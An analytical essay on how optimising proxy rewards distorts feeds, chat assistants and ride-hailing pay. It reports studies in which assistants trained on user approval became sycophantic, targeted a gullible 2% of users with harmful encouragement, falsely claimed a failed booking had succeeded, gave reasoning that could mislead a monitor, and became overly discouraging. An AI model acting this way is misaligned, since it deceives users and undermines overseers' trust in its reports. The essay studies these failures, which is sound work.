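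Regulators and courts have begun to act on the claim that these platforms are addictive. The European Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok in February 2026, and a US jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive platforms, as the European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026) reports. The jury awarded $6 million. Its verdict concerned the companies' conduct and doesn't settle whether heavy use is a clinical addiction.

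### Ranking by what people say they want

A company could reduce the gap between engagement and satisfaction by asking people what they value. YouTube partly does this by asking a sample of viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, then training a model on the answers to predict how everyone else would respond. It can then use these predictions to help rank videos.

How much it counts determines the cost. Take a prank clip that holds people for 6 minutes and gets 2 stars, and a news clip that holds them for 2 minutes and gets 5. If the ranking score is

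minutes + w × predicted stars

then the prank scores 6 + 2w and the news scores 2 + 5w. The prank wins for any w below 1.33, so a company could add surveys to its formula and still show exactly the same clip. Above 1.33 the news wins, and the company gives up 4 minutes of viewing each time, at least until it finds out whether satisfied viewers come back more often.

Milli and colleagues built a timeline for each participant from the collected tweets that the person said they most wanted to see. It contained less anger, less partisanship and less hostility towards the other side than the engagement-based timeline. But it may also have contained more posts that agreed with the reader's politics, because people tend to say they want those. That is a defect if a feed should put the quality of public debate ahead of what people ask for, but a survey of users' preferences can't determine whether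 it should.

Nobody used this timeline as a live feed, so the experiment did not measure any loss in viewing. Piccardi and colleagues tested a live feed, but chose posts by content rather than survey answers. They found no significant effect on time spent, likes or reshares, and suggest that a platform could reduce hostile content with little loss of engagement.

A platform might interpret the same results differently. People who saw fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of the posts they saw, compared with 4.96% in the control group, a relative drop of 16%. They reshared 0.46%, compared with 0.74%, a relative drop of 38%. With only a few hundred people in each group, these differences could easily be due to chance. But Kuaishou treats a 0.1% change in daily users as meaningful, and YouTube's engineers reported a 0.07% gain in watch time. An experiment with 1,256 people can't rule out losses many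 times larger than these.

Companies have sometimes accepted such losses. In early 2018, Mark Zuckerberg said that changes to Facebook, including showing fewer viral videos, had cut the time people spent there by about 50 million hours a day, or roughly two minutes for each of its 1.4 billion daily users. Facebook's later decisions suggest that its willingness to accept such losses had a limit. In 2020, staff proposed changes to reduce the spread of false and divisive posts. According to an internal memo reported by The Wall Street Journal, Zuckerberg would not approve a broad version if it materially reduced meaningful social interactions, the measure that the company had introduced for its users' well-being.

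## Chat assistants trained on people's approval

Companies that run feeds mostly infer what people want from what they watch and click. Companies that make chat assistants also ask people to judge the answers, and they train the assistant to write answers that people will approve of. This rewards what people say they like rather than what holds their attention. But people usually judge an answer as soon as they have read it, before they know whether it was useful.

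### From comparisons to a reward

Engineers call the procedure *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). They begin with a language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict the next word. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company turns such a model into its assistant, ChatGPT. Its engineers first train the model to imitate good answers written by people or by existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a prompt, a set of reward signals scores the answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

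Much of the score usually comes from a reward model. To build one, developers show crowdworkers pairs of texts, record which text in each pair the workers prefer, and train a separate model on those choices until it can rate any piece of text (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023, *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*).

The standard link between ratings and choices, as Wang and colleagues note, is the *Bradley–Terry model*. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores a and b, then

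P(a person prefers A) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

The formula's prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 points to both changes nothing. If the scores are equal, it predicts an even split. If A scores 1 point more than B, it predicts that 73% of people will choose A, and if A scores 2 points more, it predicts 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

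Further training on these scores can make an assistant nearly always give the kind of answer that only a modest majority prefers. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) gives the example of 60% of judges preferring direct answers and 40% preferring answers with caveats. The formula then scores direct answers 0.41 points higher. Suppose the assistant starts out giving each kind half the time, and training penalises it for moving away from the starting model. With a penalty weight (λ) of 1, it would end up giving direct answers 60% of the time, matching the judges. With a weight of 0.1, it would give them 98% of the time, and with no penalty, always. In the same way, a mild general preference for flattery could produce an assistant that flatters nearly everyone.

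Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, who co-wrote the Berkeley white paper, argue that this training method inherits assumptions from control engineering, where a given action in a given situation always earns the same reward. People's preferences, however, change over time, and some economists doubt that anyone can measure them well, partly because people also have preferences about their preferences. In 2023, Lambert and colleagues also complained that outsiders could test finished assistants but rarely got to examine the reward models, where developers turn people's values into a number.

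### Approval before the consequences

Suppose someone asks an assistant whether to leave a steady job and open a café. One answer praises the idea, and another points out that the budget leaves out three months' rent. The person presses thumbs up or thumbs down within seconds. The quality of the advice depends on what happens over the next two years, but none of that affects the reward.

People's approval when they read an answer is a proxy for whether it helped them. It is a good proxy when someone asks for a spreadsheet formula and can see at once whether it works. It is much worse when people ask for advice because they can't judge the matter themselves. In those cases it can reward *sycophancy*, telling people what they want to hear.

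*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists several reasons why people might approve of a bad answer. They may like having their views confirmed, the harm may come later, or they may not see what the assistant did. Some may reward harmful answers on purpose. Paid judges have some of these weaknesses too, but the model normally has no information about the judge who will score it, so it can exploit only weaknesses that judges have in common. A user, however, reveals a good deal in conversation, so the model can adapt to that person.

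It is less clear how much of assistants' sycophancy comes from this training. Williams and colleagues point out that models may also learn it from the human-written text they are first trained on, which presumably contains plenty of flattery.

Researchers can measure the simplest kind of sycophancy by asking a model a factual question twice, once plainly and once with a wrong belief attached ("I think the answer is X"). If a model gets 10 questions in 100 wrong when asked plainly and 25 wrong when the user suggests a wrong answer, the extra 15 errors come from agreeing with the user. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* uses this method and finds that training a model to sound warm can increase such agreement. The test doesn't work for the café question, which has no answer key.

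### What sycophantic answers do to people's judgement

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied questions that have no reference answer. They looked at whether assistants endorse what people have done or plan to do, and how that endorsement affects them. They cite surveys in which nearly a third of American teenagers said they had serious conversations with AI instead of with people, and nearly half of American adults under 30 said they had asked AI for relationship advice.

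The team gave 11 leading models more than 11,000 requests for advice and descriptions of questionable behaviour. It reports that, overall, the models affirmed people's actions 49% more often than human respondents did. Two thousand of the requests were posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was in the wrong. The team chose only posts where readers had voted against the writer, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. They also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful or dishonest actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

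Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in the wrong in a quarrel and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real quarrel of their own for eight turns with a chatbot set either to affirm what they had done or to challenge it. Participants then answered questions on scales from 1 to 7.

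| Effect of an affirming reply, compared with a critical one | Imagined quarrel | Imagined quarrel, source varied | Real quarrel, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support. Telling participants that the reply came from an AI system rather than a person made them trust it less but did not reduce its effect on their judgement. Changing the tone made no difference either. A warm tone is therefore not the problem in itself, although training a model to be warm may also change what it agrees with.

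Participants rated the affirming replies 9–15% higher in quality and were about 13% more willing to return to the affirming assistant in both the imagined quarrel and the live chat. A reward model trained on such ratings would learn to favour the answers that made people less willing to apologise. Many participants described the affirming chatbot as objective or fair, so they would not have known to rate it lower.

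The experiments had no neutral condition, because readers tended to take neutral replies as support. The differences therefore combine the effects of flattery and criticism, and some of the gap may exist because critical replies made people more willing to apologise. The "dependence" in the title is people's stated wish, after one session, to use the assistant again. Evidence about longer use is weaker. *How AI sycophancy shapes learner autonomy in digitalized learning* found that students who saw their AI tutor as sycophantic also reported more dependence on it and less autonomy, but dependent students may be more likely to choose agreeable tutors, or to notice when a tutor is agreeable.

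### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, that made the assistant noticeably more sycophantic. According to the company, the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI responded on the night of Sunday 27 April by changing the model's standing instructions. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

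The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI says that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal gives a candid answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while predicted thumbs give the candid answer 0.4 and the flattering one 0.8. If thumbs make up a share w of the total reward, the totals are:

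candid: 0.7 − 0.3w

flattering: 0.5 + 0.3w

The candid answer scores higher only when w is below one third. Raising w from 30% to 40% would therefore switch the assistant from the candid answer to the flattering one, even if each signal still gave both answers the same scores as before. OpenAI's account does not include the actual weights.

OpenAI's standard tests of ability and behaviour looked good before the release, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. It also gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use with those for the old model. These users seemed to like the new model, but this was poor evidence that the new reward was safe, because the trial measured much the same approval that the reward had trained the model to win. A few expert testers, who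 provided the nearest thing to an independent check, said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let some users try models early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

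OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but it is the company's early assessment of its own mistake. OpenAI wrote that the changes "may have played a part" and did not report the effect of removing the thumbs signal alone. In its first statement, quoted by a user in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". On this account the episode was a proxy gap, since OpenAI withdrew a model that test users had liked. Cheng and colleagues' findings suggest why another company might have kept it. If people return more readily to an assistant that agrees with them, sycophancy can benefit a company that wants people to use its product more.

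### Targeting the people who reward manipulation

Williams and colleagues tested what could happen if developers relied much more heavily on user feedback. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already received safety training. Other language models played the users and rated each conversation positive or negative. The researchers trained the assistant on those ratings, then repeated the process with new conversations. They used 128,000 opening prompts covering 28 kinds of situation.

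Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The assistant learned to encourage simulated users to take drugs or steal when they wanted encouragement, and to agree with even the most extreme views when they asked about politics. In another test, the assistant tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user could not see the error. Users tended to rate the assistant negatively when it admitted the failure, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

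Most real users would presumably object to a therapist who encouraged them to take drugs. The researchers therefore reduced to 2% the share of simulated users who rewarded such advice, and described those users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The assistant learned to recognise them and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else suitable advice. It still did this when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

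Training on approval can reward an assistant for targeting even a small minority of users. Suppose 98 users in 100 approve only of responsible advice and 2 approve only of harmful encouragement. An assistant that treats everyone alike gets at most 98 approvals, while one that can tell the two groups apart can get all 100. The gain shrinks with the size of the minority but never becomes negative, so good ratings from everyone else do not protect the people the assistant targets.

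An average score across users can hide such behaviour. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed little change in the trained models, and none when 2% of users were open to manipulation. Williams and colleagues also tried mixing safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking test the assistant stopped lying and learned to talk people out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

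When the researchers had the assistant write out its reasoning before answering, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. A monitor who read that reasoning for signs of bad intent might have been reassured. But the reasoning may not reflect how the model reaches its answer, so it is weak evidence of whether the model planned to deceive.

The researchers simulated all the users and decided what those users would reward. Williams and colleagues reply that the result matters as long as a few real users give similar feedback, and some almost certainly do. Whether a commercial assistant would learn to identify those users would depend on how often they rate answers and on what else is in the reward, which in the experiment was user feedback alone. Training over as many as ten turns did not produce significantly more harm than training over one or two, but the training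 was unstable, so this is weak evidence about what better methods would do.

### Companions selected for engagement

Developers can also reward a chatbot for keeping people talking, without using approval buttons. Chai Research runs an app on which millions of people a day talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company tried to make these chatbots more engaging.

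The company's language model wrote four possible replies to each message, and a reward model picked the one to send. This method, called best-of-n sampling, left the language model itself unchanged. The reward model was trained on records of past conversations. In the simplest version, a reply counted as a success if the user wrote back and as a failure if the user left, even if they left because the reply had settled their worry.

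The company randomly assigned new users to chatbots with different reward models or with none. Each group had at least 10,000 users, whom the company followed for 30 days. The table shows changes relative to the chatbot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Length of conversations | Users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will keep talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
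| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

If 10 users in 100 would have returned on day 30 anyway, a 30.3% increase means about 13 did. In other tests, conversations became up to 70% longer. YouTube and Kuaishou reported gains of only fractions of a percent, but they were improving systems they had already tuned, while Chai compared its method with no selection at all.

The replies that produced the longest conversations did not bring the most people back. A reward model trained to predict whether users would ask for a different reply, a direct sign of dissatisfaction, raised retention twice as much as one trained to predict whether they would keep talking. Star ratings were less useful to the company. About 84% were already the maximum of four stars, and a reward model trained to predict four-star replies made no clear difference to the length of conversations.

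Irvine and colleagues treat long conversations and return visits as signs that people enjoy themselves. They did not measure whether users felt better or worse, or saw less of their friends. Adorno and colleagues' simulated companions, which relieved loneliness without reducing it, would have done well by Chai's measures. A more worrying possibility is that rewarding longer conversations also rewards chatbots for endorsing delusions. *Characterizing the spiral*, an article on delusions associated with AI, cites research by Moore and colleagues in which conversations tended to continue when chatbots endorsed a user's delusions or told them they had grand significance. Deluded users may talk for longer anyway, so this doesn't show that the endorsement kept them talking. But a reward model trained to predict whether conversations continue would learn from the association either way.

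### Messages tuned to win an audience

An assistant can also write for an audience other than its user. A seller, a candidate or a publisher may train it on the reactions of the customers, voters or readers they want to win over. In that case, the operator's interests may conflict with the audience's.

El and Zou (2025) simulated training on people's approval in *Moloch's Bargain*, using two small open models, Qwen and Llama. The models wrote sales pitches from real product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each item, 20 simulated people with different personalities chose between two messages. El and Zou trained the models on the winning messages and, in one version, also trained them to predict what the audience thought of each message. They instructed the models to remain truthful, then used a stronger model to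 check the messages for several kinds of harmful content.

The table shows the share of messages with each problem, before and after training with the audience's comments.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresenting the product | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
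| Social media: disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

The paper's most striking finding is that the share of Qwen's social media posts containing disinformation rose by 188.6%, from 1.7% to 4.8%. Most of the other increases are small in absolute terms, though they would add up for a firm that sends a million messages.

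In El and Zou's experiment, training on an audience's choices usually made the messages worse, but success and dishonesty did not always increase together. Llama won more readers on social media while spreading less disinformation. Under the simpler training method, Qwen's sales pitches misrepresented products more often (1.4% of the time, up from 0.9%) but won almost no additional customers. These results don't fit El and Zou's description of a bargain in which a model gains success by giving up good behaviour.

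In the one case the researchers checked, simulation predicted real people's choices fairly well. The simulated customers chose sales pitches from the trained Llama model in about 56% of comparisons, and real people chose them in 520 of 925 (56%).

### Assistants in 2026

Cheng and colleagues tested models of roughly GPT-4o's generation. Developers have been trying to reduce sycophancy since the GPT-4o episode, so the study's figures may overstate how often current assistants flatter people. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that sycophancy was "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6. It also reported a slight increase in "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. An assistant that finds fault with every plan would do better on a test that counted only flattery, but it would be no more useful to the person with the café than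 one that praises every plan.

Agreeing with users is only one way an assistant can please someone at the expense of the truth. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the model was less likely than earlier ones to claim falsely that it had finished a task. But it was more willing than other recent Claude models to say things it knew were false when an operator instructed it to and it judged the harm to be low. Users do not usually see the operator's instructions.

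These are a company's measurements of its own models, mostly relative to earlier versions. They can show that sycophancy fell, but a reader can't tell from "markedly improved" how often the assistant still sides with someone who is in the wrong.

### Personal rewards

Gârbacea argues that training on everybody's combined preferences is itself a mistake. Developers collect judgements from a few thousand people, who are disproportionately Western and educated, and then serve billions. A nurse and a patient need different explanations of the same diagnosis, and an average of the two may suit neither. One alternative splits the reward into a part that applies to everyone and a part that depends on the user:

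reward = shared standard + this user's preferences

Personal rewards could reduce sycophancy for people who don't want it. In the example where 60 of 100 judges are on one side, suppose that those 60 like flattery and the other 40 like candour. Training on the combined preferences gives nearly everyone flattery, while personal rewards would give it only to the 60.

But those 60 may include the people who most need to hear an objection. With a separate reward for each of them, a flattering answer has to please only the person it flatters, and nothing in the personal part of the reward discourages it. Williams and colleagues expect the targeting they observed to get worse if developers train a separate version of a model for each user. In their experiment the assistant had to infer from context who would reward manipulation, whereas a personal reward would already contain that information.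 Memory raises a similar concern. OpenAI says that ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a general effect.

Gârbacea accepts that personalisation could create filter bubbles, fix people's values in place and make manipulation easier, and proposes limits on it that apply to everyone. The idea is sound for things like length, vocabulary and technical depth, where the user is the best judge. It is much harder to apply to the café. "Be gentle with me" is a reasonable request about tone, but an assistant could satisfy it either by mentioning the missing rent kindly or by leaving it out. Users would often approve more if it were left out, so the shared part of the reward has to detect the omission and penalise it enough to outweigh the user's pleasure.

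### Judging after the consequences

Part of the problem is that people judge too early, so developers could ask them again later. A traveller who rated the booking assistant at the airport would not approve of it if the ticket didn't exist. Cheng and colleagues urge developers to optimise for long-term social outcomes as well as short-term satisfaction, but they did not test a way to do this.

Delay makes the signal noisier, because the café's success also depends on the rent, the weather and a rival across the street. Suppose a flattering answer raises immediate approval from 50% to 70%. By a standard rule of thumb, a developer would need ratings from about 100 people per answer to detect the difference reliably. If the candid answer raises the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 55%, the developer would need about 1,600 people per answer, and would have to wait two years for the outcomes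 and hope that the people who replied were typical.

Ratings given after users act on advice can also reward bad advice. In one simulation by Williams and colleagues, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who went ahead had a pleasant experience and then rated the rest of the conversation more highly, so the assistant learned to play down the risks. These users gave their ratings after the first consequence of their choice but before any later ones. The researchers call the set-up unrealistic, but it illustrates how much the assistant's behaviour can depend on when the developer collects ratings.

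People's standards may also have changed by then, which is the preference shift problem again. If an assistant persuades someone that a quarrel was the other person's fault, they may still think so a year later and be grateful for the support. The developer does not ask the other person, who never received an apology and would give a different account.

Companies already track return visits, and for feeds there was some reason to prefer this delayed signal to minutes watched. The case is weaker for assistants, because people in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues were more willing to return to the assistant that flattered them. Chai's 30-day measure would probably reward flattery too. Delaying the measurement therefore helps most when the consequences come soon, are visible to the person and fall mainly on them, as with bookings, repairs or computer code.

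### Written principles

Developers can also write down how an assistant should behave and reward it for complying. Anthropic trains its Claude models to follow a document it calls a constitution, though it still employs people to choose between answers to help improve the models. A principle such as "do not flatter" can count against an answer that nearly every user likes, which a measure of approval can't do.

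Written principles have to affect training and testing to work. When OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, its published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. El and Zou's models broke an instruction to be truthful more often after training than before, because the instruction was in the prompt while the reward came from the audience's choices.

Developers often use another AI model to judge whether each answer follows the principle. Wang and colleagues warn that the assistant then learns to give answers that model rates highly, and inherits its blind spots. Williams and colleagues found that giving their filtering model a list of principles was not clearly better than giving it a general instruction to look for harm. Encouraging someone to steal is easy to recognise as a violation, but talking a traveller out of a trip may look like helpful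 caution if the judge has no record that the booking tool failed.

### Leaving user ratings out of the reward

The simplest change would be to keep users' raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings out of training and use paid judges instead. These judges don't know the user and have less reason to enjoy flattery meant for someone else, and an assistant can't adapt to each of them. This would remove much of the opportunity to target particular users, though judges who like agreeable answers would still reward those answers.

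It would also discard useful information. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and Chai found that requests for a different reply better predicted whether people came back. A company could use such complaints to choose conversations for trained reviewers to read, and base the reward on the reviewers' judgement. Reviewers would still find a wrong date or a failed booking, but an honest answer that annoyed someone would not automatically lose reward. This costs more than counting thumbs. Reviewers would also see more conversations that people disliked than ones in which flattery had pleased them, so they would need to read a sample of popular answers too.

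Even if engineers train several versions of a model without user ratings, they still select for approval if they release the version that users like best, as in the outer loop that Krueger and colleagues studied. OpenAI's changes after April 2025 address this only partly. None of the changes it listed removed user ratings from training or from its trials, but it did commit to blocking releases based on testers' concerns, even when user ratings are good.

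## Work assignment, pay and prices

A system that assigns work affects what workers earn. Ride-hailing is a well-documented case because DiDi, a Chinese company, and Lyft, an American one, have both published accounts of how they use reinforcement learning to match drivers with riders.

### How DiDi and Lyft match drivers with riders

Lyft collects ride requests for a few seconds and assigns them together, because sending each rider the nearest free driver can increase total pickup time. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023), which describes Lyft's system, gives an example. Driver B is 2 minutes from the first rider and driver A is 3 minutes away, so the nearest-driver rule sends B. A second rider then appears, 5 minutes from B but 10 from A. The two pickups take 12 minutes in total, but they would have taken 8 with the drivers swapped.

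Assigning requests in batches still ignores where each trip leaves the driver, and reinforcement learning fills this gap. In Lyft's system, the state is a driver's location and the time, along with local supply and demand. The action is to serve a particular request or stay idle. The reward is what the driver earns from the trip, or zero for staying idle. From this the system learns a value, V, for each state, which estimates what an average driver there will earn over the next few hours. If one driver who starts in Oakland at 7 am goes on to earn $300 and another earns $150, the value of that state is $225. After each match, the system updates the value of the place where the driver started:

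V(start) ← V(start) + α[fare + γᵈ × V(destination) − V(start)]

Here α sets how far each new trip moves the estimate, and d is the length of the trip, so the system discounts later earnings more after a long trip. Lyft also uses the part in square brackets, adjusted for the chance of a cancellation, to score each possible match. Suppose a driver is in an area with a value of $45. One request pays $20 and ends in a suburb with a value of $30, and another pays $15 and ends at an airport with a value of $50. Ignoring the discount, the first scores 20 + 30 − 45 = 5 and the second scores 15 + 50 − 45 = 20, so the system ranks the trip with the lower fare higher.

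*Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues, 2022) describes DiDi's system, which works in much the same way. Its state is the driver's location, and its reward is the fare, or zero when the driver is idle. It matches drivers with riders every two seconds and updates its values every ten. Its score for a match can also include a penalty for something the company wants to avoid, such as a long pickup.

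DiDi and Lyft each tested their system by switching it on and off for all drivers in a city. If they had given it to a random half of drivers, the better positioning of that half would have affected the other half, because both shared the same streets. In DiDi's two-week trial in five cities, drivers' total income was 1.34% higher with the new system, and the share of requests that ended in a completed trip was 0.42% higher. Income fell by 0.74% in one of the smaller cities. The researchers suspect that drivers and riders there were so spread out that a short-sighted method already worked well. DiDi's trial may have understated the effect, because DiDi switched every three hours and Lyft found that its system took two or three hours to settle after each switch.

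In Lyft's month of tests, the system reduced the share of requests for which Lyft could find no driver by 13% and riders' cancellations by 3%. Five-star ratings rose by 1%, and the company estimated the extra revenue at more than $30 million a year. Azagirre and colleagues say that drivers, riders and the company all benefited, which is plausible, since less wasted driving leaves more time for paid trips. But the results they list don't include drivers' hourly earnings. DiDi measured the total income of all drivers, which can rise while each driver earns less per hour, if more drivers are on the road or each spends longer waiting.

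Designers also choose the reward in these systems. *An End-to-End Reinforcement Learning Based Approach for Micro-View Order-Dispatching in Ride-Hailing* (2024) trains its matching system with a reward based on the distance drivers travel to pick people up in quiet periods, and on total fares in busy periods. Pickup distance matters most to passengers, while total fares matter more to drivers.

### A cost the reward leaves out

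Suppose a company can choose between two plans for an evening. Plan X completes 100 trips, and drivers spend a total of 30 hours waiting for work. Plan Y completes 102 trips with 45 hours of waiting. The table shows each plan's score, which is its number of trips minus a penalty for each hour of waiting.

| Charge per idle hour | Plan X | Plan Y | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 102 | Y |
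| 0.1 trips | 97 | 97.5 | Y |
| 0.2 trips | 94 | 93 | X |

Plan Y gains 2 trips over plan X but adds 15 idle hours, so the two plans are equally good if an idle hour is valued at 2/15 of a trip, or about 0.13 trips. If a trip is worth £20, that is £2.67 an hour. Anyone who values an hour of a driver's time at more than that should prefer plan X, but a system that counts only trips will choose plan Y.

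Plan Y benefits the company, while the drivers do the extra waiting. If drivers keep £15 of each £20 fare, the two extra trips earn them £30 in total for 15 more hours of waiting, or £2 an hour before fuel. The company gains £10 and, if it doesn't pay drivers to wait, spends nothing on those hours. This is a small example of what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved about attributes that a reward omits.

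The published systems are less crude than this example. In Lyft's, waiting earns no reward, which lowers the estimated value of the place where the driver waits. The system therefore learns to prefer trips that end where drivers are soon busy again. But a reward of zero leaves out the driver's car expenses and lost time during an idle hour. The matching system also takes the number of drivers as given, so if a company recruits twice as many, waiting will increase even if every match is perfect.

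DiDi's formula can include a penalty on waiting, but adding one would not be enough to protect drivers. Its engineers chose the formula's weights by searching for those that did best in simulation on an overall objective, such as total driver income. A waiting penalty would therefore get a large weight only if that improved the objective. To make reducing waiting a goal in its own right, the company would have to include it in the objective.

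### Pay at Uber after 2023

*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at the University of Oxford, examines how algorithmic pay affects Uber drivers in the UK. Uber used to charge passengers by time and distance and keep a fixed share of the fare, most recently 25%. It introduced dynamic pricing in London in early 2023 and across the country by that summer. An algorithm now sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip, using location, time, the chance of a cancellation and other factors that Uber does not disclose.

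Uber does not tell drivers what each passenger paid, so the researchers used data protection law, which gives people a right to a copy of the data a company holds on them. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that supports gig workers, requested the data on behalf of 258 drivers and obtained records of more than 1.5 million trips from 2016 to 2024. Drivers, including 15 who attended a workshop, helped the team choose what to measure.

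Hourly pay depends on which hours are counted as work. Uber pays drivers only while they are on the way to a passenger or carrying one. An employment tribunal also counted time spent logged in and available for work, and the UK Supreme Court upheld that view in 2021. The table gives average pay under both definitions of working time, adjusted for inflation but before costs such as fuel and insurance.

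| Hours counted | Year before dynamic pricing | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| All time logged in and available | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Only time with a job | £37.01 | £35.91 |

Drivers' pay per hour of available time fell by 14%, while their pay per hour of work fell by 3%. Dividing the first rate by the second suggests that drivers had a job for about 60% of their available time before the change and 53% after it. If so, roughly four fifths of the fall in hourly pay came from extra waiting and one fifth from lower pay while working. This calculation is not in the paper and is approximate, because it divides averages. In most months since 2023, drivers spent more time waiting for their next job than carrying passengers.

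Uber's mean share of the fare was still 25%, but the median was 29%. On some trips Uber kept more than half the fare, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. The University of Oxford's *New Oxford research reveals Uber’s algorithmic pricing leaves drivers and passengers worse* reports a rise in commission from about 25% to 29%, which is true of the median but not of the mean.

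Uber took a larger share of the more expensive trips, so it could keep more of the total fares even if its average share per trip was unchanged. Suppose it keeps 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £30 fare. The average of the two rates is 25%, but Uber keeps £13 of the £40, or 32.5%. Binns and colleagues estimate that the amount Uber kept from each hour a driver worked, after paying the driver, rose from £8.47 to £11.70 between 2020–22 and 2023–24. They describe their hourly pay figures as adjusted for inflation but not these, so part of this 38% rise may reflect general inflation.

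Uber had already responded to press reports that it sometimes took as much as 47%. A spokesman said this was "not the case when averaged out over the week" and that Uber's share had been stable for many years. The unchanged mean share supports that statement, but the spokesman didn't address how the share varies with the fare. Uber also calculates its share differently, subtracting passengers' discounts and some fees from its own part.

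Of the 114 drivers who worked throughout the year before and the year after the change, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. Binns and colleagues point out that these two groups had earned similar amounts before and then diverged. This is weak evidence of growing inequality, because the researchers grouped drivers by whether their pay later rose or fell, which guaranteed some divergence.

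The study also reports that pay became less predictable. The team trained models on one year's trips, using more than 60 details of each trip, and tested them on a later year's pay. A score of 1 means a perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than guessing the average. Models trained on 2021 scored 0.84 on 2022, but models trained on 2022 scored −54 on 2023. Experience from before the change might therefore have misled a driver. But models trained on 2023 scored 0.89 on 2024, so the new system had patterns that a driver could perhaps learn. Models trained on 2017 also scored 0.79 on 2023, which would be surprising if dynamic pricing had made all earlier experience useless. Uber changed how it recorded some payments in February 2022, and something unusual about that year's data may partly explain the score of −54.

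The sample is small compared with Uber's roughly 100,000 UK drivers, and it consists of volunteers from a workers' rights scheme, who may have had more trouble with Uber than most. The researchers say they cannot isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay or waiting, because passenger demand and the number of drivers also changed. Several drivers in the workshop blamed their longer waits on a wave of recruitment. The figures on Uber's share are firmer, because the new pricing directly causes that share to vary from trip to trip.

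Uber has not published how it sets prices, and nobody outside the company can say whether it uses reinforcement learning to do so. The study is therefore evidence about algorithmic pay, but not specifically about reinforcement learning. It is useful here because it measures hourly earnings and waiting time, which the reported trials at DiDi and Lyft did not.

### Would a better measure help the drivers?

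Uber already records when drivers are logged in without a job, and the researchers calculated the waiting time from Uber's own files. If Uber gives that time little weight, it is probably not because the time is hard to count. The waiting would be a proxy gap if a company cared about drivers' time but had failed to measure it. The company could then add idle hours to the reward, much as Cursor fixed its coding model by counting invalid calls as failures.

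A conflict of interest explains drivers' waits between rides better than an inaccurate proxy does. Idle drivers are useful to a ride-hailing company because passengers are more likely to find a car nearby. One driver in the Oxford workshop said it costs Uber nothing to have every driver on the road at once. If Uber wants cars standing by, a more accurate measure of what it wants would not shorten the wait. Drivers who earn too little will leave, and the company will then struggle to serve passengers, but it can let earnings fall a long way before that happens if new drivers keep signing up.

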